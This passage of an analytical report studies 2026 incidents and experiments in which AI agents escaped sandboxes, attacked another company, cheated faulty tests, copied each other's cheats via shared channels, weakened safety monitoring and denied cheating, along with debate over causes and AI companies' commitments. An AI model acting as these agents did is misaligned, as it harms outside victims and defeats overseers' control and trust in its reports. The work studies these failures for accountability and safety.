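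A small *e* can still add up over a long run. Each attempt can also end the run in other ways, because the agent may finish the task, give up or trigger a monitor that stops it. If *h* is the chance that a run ends on a given attempt for any of these reasons, including an out-of-scope effect, and the chances stay constant, then the probability of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

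This explains why impossible tasks are so dangerous. An agent will probably finish a possible task eventually, which ends the danger. Suppose the task is impossible, no monitor intervenes, *e* is 1 in 1,000 and the agent may make 1,000 attempts. If it never gives up, the probability of an out-of-scope effect is about 63%. If it has a 0.9% chance of giving up on each attempt, the probability falls to about 10%, even though the sandbox is no stronger and the agent is just as willing to break out on each attempt.

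The formula is a simplification. An agent that meets a barrier may learn from it and try something cleverer, so *a* and *b* change during a run and influence each other. Bouke therefore does not treat *a* as a fixed trait of the agent or *b* as a fixed trait of the environment. The more immediate problem is that the incident reports omit most blocked attempts, so nobody can calculate *a* or *b* from them.

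### The ratio of 47

One published case, OpenAI's ExploitGym test, allows a comparison. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Bouke uses these figures to estimate how much more likely an unsolved task was to appear on the board than a solved one.

The ratio does not depend on how many tasks were discussed, so OpenAI did not need to publish that number. If it was 100, then 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved tasks (1%) came up on the board, a ratio of about 47. For any other number D, the ratio is (0.93 × D / 198) ÷ (0.07 × D / 700), and D cancels out.

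The ratio is large enough that the link between hard tasks and the message board is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 93% figure is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 92.5% to 93.5%, and the ratio anywhere from about 44 to 51. The calculation is valid only if both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

The 47-fold ratio concerns which tasks agents discussed on a forbidden message board, which is very different from hacking another company, so it does not show that an impossible task makes an agent 47 times as likely to break out. "Never solved" also includes tasks that are very hard but possible. Agents presumably spent far longer on these tasks than on ones they could finish, so they had more time to find the board and post on it, and the rate per hour or per attempt may have differed much less. Once one agent had raised a task, others could join in, so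 the tasks are not independent observations. All the data come from a single test at OpenAI, which had trained the agents to persist and collaborate.

Bouke's other figures depend heavily on one person's reading. A single auditor extracted the answers from all 22 reports, and a second person answered three of the questions again without seeing the first set. They agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents were involved and in 77% on whether the agent stopped, but in only 55% on whether the task was possible. Most disagreements on that last question arose because one reader inferred an answer and the other recorded "unknown". The count of six impossible tasks is therefore the least reliable number in the audit, and it could easily be higher, since nine reports don't establish whether the task was possible. The auditor also designed the formula, so the questions favour the information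 it requires.

Bouke proposes that future incident reports state, at a minimum, whether the task was possible, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, what gap allowed the effect, how many agents took part and how they communicated, and when the event happened, was discovered and became public. Most companies could supply this information within days. The list does not include the number of runs, so even if a company reported everything on it, outsiders still could not calculate a rate.

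## What experiments and outside reviews add

Experiments can show how often agents behave a certain way because the experimenter knows the total number of runs, which incident reports lack. The experimenter can also change one condition, keep the rest the same and see whether agents behave differently, which is hard to do with a break-in that has already happened. Several recent experiments do this for conditions that recur in the incidents, such as impossible tasks and agents that copy each other.

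### Rules that fall out of an agent's memory

On a long task, an agent can produce more text than its model can take in at once. The program running the model then replaces older text with a summary of what the agent has done, which can easily omit the rules about what it must not do. In *The Missing Boundary*, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested what happens when the summary omits those rules.

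The researchers gave five models office and IT jobs in a simulated environment, such as sorting a mailbox or recovering a missing file. An agent could always finish its job within the rules. The researchers left the rules out of the summary in half of the runs, and in half they also let the agent come across a tool for doing something forbidden, such as deleting messages. They counted only effects, so considering a forbidden action without taking it did not count as a violation. Each cell in the table gives the share of 300 runs that had an out-of-scope action.

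| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

The experiment's design almost guarantees the zeros, because an agent can't take an action that the environment doesn't offer. The useful comparison is between 28 violations in 300 runs with the rules visible and 165 with the rules missing. Telling the agent that the job was urgent made much less difference, raising the rate from 14.5% to 17.7% across all conditions.

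The researchers then tested agents on ten new kinds of job, each with time pressure and a forbidden tool. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none of 250 when the rules stayed in view. For four of these jobs, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the rules. Agents never broke them, compared with 87% of runs when the summary left them out. So shortening an agent's memory seems harmless if the summary keeps the rules.

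A visible rule helps a great deal, but how much depends on the job. The researchers' conclusion that restoring the rules eliminates the failures is too strong, since the 28 violations in their first experiment happened while the rules were visible.

The 55% may also not measure the kind of loss of control that worries people. A new employee who undoes a software release because nobody mentioned that the release needed a manager's approval has made a mistake, but few people would call them uncontrollable. The 9.33% is closer to a measure of defiance. Forgotten rules can't explain the Hugging Face attack either, because many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

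### Giving an agent a way to stop

Impossible tasks played a part in several of the summer's incidents. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had already measured how agents respond to such tasks. The correct answer to one of their programming problems is 2, but the automatic test accepts only 3. The researchers told agents to follow the written description and leave the tests alone.

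OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of these problems, which the researchers had adapted from repairs to real software. When the researchers let agents end a run immediately by flagging a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

Bouke points out that the researchers did not record the flags as a separate outcome. Perhaps agents were as ready to cheat as before but left first, or perhaps the offer changed how they approached the whole task. A developer gains in either case, and Zhong and colleagues found only a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary problems. But the option has to work, and the abort command in Anthropic's January incident was broken.

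The wording of the instructions also mattered, but its effect was hard to predict. On an easier set of problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the set adapted from real software, strict instructions cut it only from 66% to 54%. Because the rate varies so much with the problems and the instructions, it makes little sense to quote any of these figures as GPT-5's overall cheating rate.

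Newer tests have the same difficulty. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a hacking benchmark, but part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of passes and the second is a share of all logs. Warnings and explicit prohibitions reduced cheating in Kouremetis's tests from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

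### Comparing one company's models with another's

Incident counts can't show whose models behave better. Comparing models requires giving them the same tasks, as a security start-up did for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026 and covers cheating by 20 models in 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI agents doing ordinary tasks. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

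The small differences may be noise. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. With only 125 runs, a rate of 0.8% would represent a single run. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too narrow to explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so they stay out of training data. According to Faisal, Gray Swan covers the cost of the public tests and has written rules on conflicts of interest, which it needs because AI developers also buy private evaluations from it.

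These results suggest that developers can limit cheating, because the rates vary widely between companies and between one company's models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The evidence on self-regulation is mixed. Some developers have reduced cheating to a few per cent, at least on these tasks, while others released models that cheat about half the time.

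OpenAI's first place is also surprising because the company was responsible for the largest incident of the summer, the July attack on Hugging Face. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models that carried out the attack, and OpenAI may well have trained it better. But those models had been given hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and could exchange messages. Astra's good score on everyday jobs is weak evidence about how it would behave under those conditions.

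### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested the effect of a shared channel in 17 experiments. They used problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to abort and explain if they could not finish. Vaid wrote down the predictions and the planned analysis before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick whichever comparison turns out well.

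In Vaid's experiment, AI agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file that listed each teammate's last submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nobody had planted a cheater in those teams, but 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

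In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a faulty test that no honest solution can pass. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if the file marked it as accepted.

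Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But cheating did not always spread. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents broke the rule.

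About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents in the study ran on one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models also copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic's models are not immune in general, though. Vaid cites a study by other researchers in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

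Persuasion among agents may explain only part of the Hugging Face attack, even though most of the agents on the message board joined in. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Some may have arrived inclined to misbehave, while others may have been persuaded there. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat, but they can't show how much of the July attack came from persuasion.

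The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind agent that found a flaw in the program checking its mathematical proofs. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Before long, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

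*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. When a scenario is designed to make a model write something sinister, the output may mostly reflect the scenario.

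Some of this applies to the newer experiments. The Tencent researchers removed the rules and then offered the agent a way to break them, and Zhong and colleagues made it impossible to succeed honestly. The 55% and 54% figures are therefore not forecasts for an agent in a real office.

On other points the newer work is better than what Summerfield and colleagues criticised. These experiments have comparison groups, and they count what agents did instead of guessing at their motives. An artificial setting is also less of a problem when comparing conditions than when estimating how often a behaviour occurs. Even if nobody would encounter Vaid's faulty tests in ordinary work, the jump from 4% to 94% still needs an explanation, and the only planned difference in the follow-up experiments was what the agents saw.

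The usual reply to the objection is that real incidents have since shown the same behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and Gemini guessed a stranger's password, though neither developer had set out to test for this. The conditions also match those in the experiments, because some agents had impossible tasks and others used a channel that nobody had intended them to share. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving sandboxes or fabricating results.

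That is good evidence that such behaviour can appear without a researcher trying to provoke it, but much weaker evidence about ordinary use. Only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit involved a product that a customer was using, and many of the others happened in hacking tests. The incidents count as "real" mainly because the victims were real, though the circumstances were often about as artificial as those of an experiment.

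The incidents do not settle the dispute over interpretation. The Decoder describes the agents in METR's 44 cases as acting "deliberately", a word that Summerfield and colleagues would want justified. Anthropic's experience supports them, since Anthropic later withdrew most of its first explanation for its break-ins. A company can reasonably worry about its agents' behavior without knowing the cause, but it will struggle to choose a remedy.

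### What 102 evaluations left out

Nearly all the results above are rates per run, and a run may contain a few attempts or thousands, so equal rates can reflect very different risks per attempt. Suppose agents take an out-of-scope action in 10% of runs in both Test A and Test B, but a run has 10 attempts in Test A and 100 in Test B. If the chance is the same on every attempt and nothing else ends a run early, it is about 1% per attempt in Test A and 0.1% in Test B. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent from Test A is almost certain to take an out-of-scope action at least once, while the agent from Test B has a 65% chance of doing so.

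Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, to see whether outsiders could work out the risk per attempt. None recorded everything needed. Most (87) recorded an out-of-scope effect or a broken instruction, and 26 recorded a safe stop as a separate outcome, but only 20 did both. In 79, an agent that used up its attempts counted the same as one that failed, even though it might have acted out of scope or broken an instruction on the next attempt.

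Few evaluations recorded attempts that a barrier blocked, but two did. In one, agents running on a particular model attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, agents made such an attempt in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). The agents in the second evaluation tried more often but met a stronger barrier, so their lower success rate does not mean they were better behaved.

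Some of the missing information may exist in private logs. Bouke could confirm that at least some step-by-step records had been released for 26 of the 102 evaluations, and could not determine this for another 43. Developers can best fill the gap for their own models, because they can count every attempt. If they published those counts, outsiders could tell whether incidents fell because agents behaved better or because safeguards blocked more attempts.

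### METR's review of Anthropic

Even a complete set of test results would describe only the models. To judge a company, an outsider also has to examine how it monitors its agents and what it leaves out of its public reports. METR has tried to do this by agreement with developers. For its May report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information.

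On 20 October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so its agreement is weak evidence that these would be enough for more capable models. Anthropic is also working to make its models more capable, which steadily removes the main reason for METR's agreement. METR's judgement of the July 2026 models therefore can't simply be applied to their successors.

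METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would probably have given the same reassuring answer for a more dangerous model, Anthropic's conclusion adds little to what METR already believed about the models' limits.

METR had also seen examples that were left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's safeguards, and they could not have discovered this from what they read.

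Anthropic deserves some credit for showing unflattering material to METR, an outside organisation that then published an unflattering review. A company that wanted only approval would have chosen a more compliant reviewer. But the unpublished examples made METR more pessimistic, which also supports the case for outside checking. Monitoring is unlikely to get easier, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that advanced models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

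The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. METR also suggested retraining models without parts of that data to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

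## Whether the cause was the agents or the companies' engineering

People who accept the same account of the Hugging Face attack still disagree about its cause. Some blame the agents, which recognised that the attack was off limits and went ahead. Others blame a sandbox that OpenAI had never properly secured, or the people who let the tests continue after several warnings. A few think the problem is the alarm about agents. The cause matters to whether AI companies have lost control of their products and whether they can regulate themselves, because failing to secure a sandbox is a different problem from building agents that no sandbox can contain.

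### Agents that recognised the limits

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Hobbhahn asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain one of this ability. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that "without proper safeguards" capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things no human told them to.

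On this view, the main cause is misalignment. The agents pursued a high score and treated the limits on their task as obstacles. If so, transcripts should show agents noticing a limit before they cross it, and similar behaviour should appear in work unrelated to hacking. A better sandbox would prevent damage, but the agents would keep trying to get out, and a more capable model might succeed.

The transcripts fit this well. The instructions told agents to use one specific vulnerability and warned that any other route would fail. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent noting that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many of the models evidently considered their work cheating, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they might not have.

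The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. The agents that first probed the package store in May were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. OpenAI describes another training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social network that had no setting for the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to take over the machine. It then changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for this.

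But the agents' behaviour also depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI measured how often its agents compromised out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when agents had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the sparser instructions it uses for research. A tendency that a company can mostly suppress in this way is less alarming than one that nothing suppresses, but some of it remains. As a crude illustration, a hundredfold cut would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and single agents made the main breakthroughs against Hugging Face.

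The agents also respected some limits. One agent considered using a stranger's email account to ask a researcher for access to a dataset, but first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first one complied. This restraint was inconsistent, since the agents were in the middle of a break-in, and Wijk and colleagues found it rare. But it is evidence that the agents did not ignore every rule.

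Hobbhahn's question also assumes that OpenAI had seriously tried to contain the model.

### A sandbox with a way out

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects that assumption. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that one connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which operators often "air gap", or physically disconnect from the internet. In an interview summarised by the AI Now Institute, she argued that basic engineering could have prevented the incident. She also called talk of autonomous models "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while presenting its models as unstoppable. The security company Bitdefender also blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its tests.

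This explanation predicts that proper isolation would end such incidents whatever model is inside, and that investigators would find ordinary mistakes.

They did find ordinary mistakes. Agents in separate sandboxes shared a login. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux flaw that was already public, and other agents found key material in a part of the package store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company did not monitor its evaluation system by default. The mistakes at Irregular and AISI were different but also ordinary, since in both cases the agents had internet access.

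The research firm Forrester identifies a worse problem in the design, which relied most on the sandbox when the agents were best placed to attack it. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests so that it could measure their full hacking ability, and it relied on the sandbox to compensate. Several of the sandbox's barriers also depended on the same package store, so a weakness in that one service let agents talk to each other, reach the internet and obtain administrator rights.

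Blaming the companies' engineering does not fit well with how much the agents discovered for themselves. They found at least three previously unknown flaws in the package store, which OpenAI could not have patched in advance. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about in early July, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. The anonymous employee said it was impossible to patch everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that lobbies on AI, told Booth that even best practice may stop being good enough.

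Khlaaf has a good reply to this, because an air gap does not require anyone to know about a flaw beforehand. OpenAI's response supports her. On 20 July, within about a day of the alert, it cut off all outbound network access for the affected research system, at least at first, and blocked the system from using the package store. Keeping the agents offline earlier would presumably have slowed research, but OpenAI was technically able to do it.

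Booth gives another example of failed containment. Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its researchers had received an email from a Mythos model that was not supposed to be able to send one. But Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that a simulated user had explicitly told the model to break out. The episode is therefore some evidence of the model's ability to escape, but very little evidence of its willingness to do so.

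Better isolation alone would probably end most break-ins during tests. It would do much less about products, because customers buy agents to work on live systems. Replit could separate a test database from a real one, but a useful coding agent would still have to touch things its customers cared about. An air gap also would not have prevented the two cases in October in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, because those agents were acting on systems inside the company.

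### Decisions and the word "rogue"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blame management in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days from 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access, to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the model, and list the points in between at which the company could have acted. They call what went wrong "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company is answerable.

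An engineer can leave a gap in a sandbox without realising it, so attributing the cause to management choice requires evidence that people were warned, had the power to stop, and carried on. OpenAI's record contains such evidence for 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue. The restart on 7 July is a weaker example, because OpenAI had made repairs and the leaders responsible apparently did not understand the message board. Covino and colleagues note that, according to press reports, someone had warned OpenAI that its way of training models could lead to incidents like this. If internal documents confirm that warning, the case for management choice becomes much stronger.

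Nguyen and colleagues' timeline overstates the scale of the message board in its 27 June entry. It says about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, but those figures belong to a later board, which agents built after OpenAI had wiped the first one. The June decision still looks bad, but the responders were not looking at 70,000 messages when they made it.

It is also unclear how much an earlier response would have achieved. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI, which conceded only that it might have responded sooner. OpenAI responded on 5 July, and the attack still happened. Stopping the tests until someone understood the agents' behaviour would very likely have prevented it, but another round of patching might not have.

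In the same summer, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta carried out break-ins, and agents at AISI, which has no product to rush to market, attempted them. Bad management at one company also can't explain this pattern, but a habit shared across the field could. Covino and colleagues think an incident like OpenAI's could have happened at any leading AI company.

For nine days in July, OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into another company, so it could not decide to stop the attack. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that these agents were beyond human control, which is right about a lasting loss of control but too strong for those nine days.

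Apart from the timeline, Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" because it suggests that an agent has intentions of its own. They argue that investigators then ask why the model behaved as it did, which makes the incident look new and unforeseeable. That impression would suit a company accused of carelessness. They want investigators to ask first who built the system, who set its limits and who was responsible for stopping it. Tucker and colleagues made a similar objection to "loss of control".

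The outside investigation of the attack gives this some support. Its agreed questions were about the models, so the public has an independent account of what the agents wrote to each other, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff decided.

But describing agents as misaligned does not have to excuse anyone. By late May OpenAI had evidence that its agents would look for ways around restrictions, which made a break-in easier to foresee and gave the company less of an excuse for failing to prevent one. OpenAI was also responsible for the agents' training, which had rewarded some of this behaviour. An investigation that did not examine why the models misbehaved would miss some of the best evidence against the company. "Misaligned" is a better word than "rogue", which implies that the behaviour had no cause, because it at least leads readers to ask who aligned the agents.

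### Whether the alarm is misplaced

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody also objects to the word “rogue”, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, and describes how OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board and created an account there under an administrator's name, replacing one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

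Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks that press coverage of an AI apocalypse distracts from the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. Bode describes the researchers sounding the alarm as overpaid young men who got frightened when their company's "automatic hacking software" did what they had programmed it to do.

If that were the full explanation, the trouble should be confined to agents told to hack, and it should cause little harm unless people misuse them. Much of the record fits this. Most of the break-ins happened during hacking tests, and the known damage was limited. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the attacking agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune.

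The spreadsheet and the social media post don't fit Bode's argument well, because nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. Even in ExploitGym, the instructions restricted the agents to one vulnerability in one target, and the agents did not follow them. Bode could reply that training had taught the agents to behave this way. That is true, but it means developers can train a behaviour into a model without intending to, which is roughly what people worried about misalignment have been saying.

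Bode mainly argues against the claim that software will become conscious and kill everyone. The incidents can be serious even if Bode is right about that, because none of the findings about them depend on agents being conscious. Bode also concedes that automated hacking has reached a frightening new scale and speed.

The charge of distraction looks weak in this case, because the alarm seems to have drawn regulators' attention to the companies. Nguyen and colleagues note that by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the Hugging Face attack. Bode may still be right to doubt that these bodies can do much with what they find.

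### How far the explanations are compatible

As in Bouke's formula, the Hugging Face attack required both agents that would leave their sandbox given the chance and a sandbox they could escape. Removing either condition would have prevented the attack, so Hobbhahn and Khlaaf can both be right about the cause each describes. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

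Management decisions affected both the agents and the engineering. OpenAI chose the training tasks, the network design and the level of monitoring. Forrester argues that the design of the test also mattered, because a benchmark that rewards success without penalising forbidden routes encourages a model to look for them. Companies should therefore treat benchmark design as a security measure.

OpenAI's remedies address both the agents and the company's engineering. It is tightening isolation, extending monitoring to training and evaluations, training models to avoid unauthorised access, and changing who can stop a run. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The staff who responded on 27 June might well have had to pause the activity under that rule, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

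The main disagreement is over whether strict isolation will keep working as models improve. Khlaaf's explanation implies that it will, and Wildeford doubts it. The summer's incidents can't settle this, because none of the agents that reached outside systems had to defeat an air gap. It would also help to know whether the agents would have done something more severe in different circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask this question, which its work at OpenAI did not cover.

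### What the cause means for the two claims

The more easily a company could have prevented an incident, the less the incident looks like a loss of control and the more it counts against self-regulation.

| If the main cause was | "They have lost control" | "They can't regulate themselves" |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that defeat good practice | Stronger | Weaker, because outside inspectors might have approved the same precautions |
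| Ordinary security failure | Weaker, because known precautions would have kept the agents in | Stronger, because the company did not take them |
| Management choice | Weaker still, because people could have stopped the runs | Strongest, because they had warnings and continued |
| Little more than exaggerated alarm | Weakest | Little changed, because Bode distrusts the companies anyway |

A company that loses control through negligence has still lost control, just as a driver who falls asleep has lost control of the car even though staying awake was possible. OpenAI therefore temporarily lost control in July, whether the cause was the agents or its own engineering. Negligence does weaken the larger claim that companies *cannot* control what they build.

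The cause also affects what a law could achieve. If companies are skipping known precautions, a regulator can require those precautions and check that companies follow them. If agents can defeat the best precautions available, requiring them will not be enough. Regulators would lack a technical solution just as the companies do, so a government would have to restrict which models companies may build or test until someone finds a better method.

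The evidence favours negligence as the reason outsiders were harmed in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked whether their machines were online, and OpenAI could have cut the connection to its package store. Misalignment explains why the agents exploited these gaps, and it is the greater worry with later models, which may be able to exploit smaller ones.

If an agent defeats good engineering practice, its developer can fairly claim to have been surprised only the first time. After that, the developer knows its precautions are inadequate and is responsible for choosing to run the agent again. The anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down a different internal deployment because the model had got out of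 its sandbox.

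## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The summer's break-ins are indirect evidence about self-regulation, because a company can lose track of its agents while keeping all its promises, or break its promises for years without an incident. Comparing what the companies promised with what they did is a more direct test, but it is difficult because many of the promises are vague and the companies hold most of the records.

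### What they promised in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes the commitments in detail. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. They also promised to make AI-generated images and sound identifiable, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

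The companies intended to follow these commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place. The commitments have little to do with what went wrong in 2026. Companies promised to test models for dangers, including those from autonomous systems, but none of the eight commitments specifies how to keep an agent contained during a test.

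The promises made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them what level of risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Some companies that signed the commitments in Seoul have not done even the easy part, which was to publish a full safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates developers on safety, found that the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework. It also advised the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Z.ai's is one of the few cases in which an outsider can say fairly confidently that a company broke its promise, because the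 promise had a deadline and anyone can check whether a framework has been published.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that the fuller versions appeared as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law may have contributed as much to the improvement as the promises made in Seoul.

### Scores against the White House promises

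Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members are also the companies that build the largest models, and some of the commitments make little sense for a company that mostly uses other companies' models, so the higher scores may not be due to membership.

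The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies, including Meta, got zero. The study gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right. None of the other five companies got more than two of the three available points, so the average could not have exceeded 21%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), which is odd, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

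Some of the promises are so vague that they would be hard to break. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the White House never defined what would count. Wang and colleagues required a company to show that it had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, though a looser standard could have passed nearly every company.

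OpenAI's first place has little bearing on the events of July 2026. The evidence ends a year and a half earlier. The scoring also did not cover sandboxes or who could stop a test, so OpenAI could have scored 100% and still connected its agents to the package store.

### Too harsh and too generous

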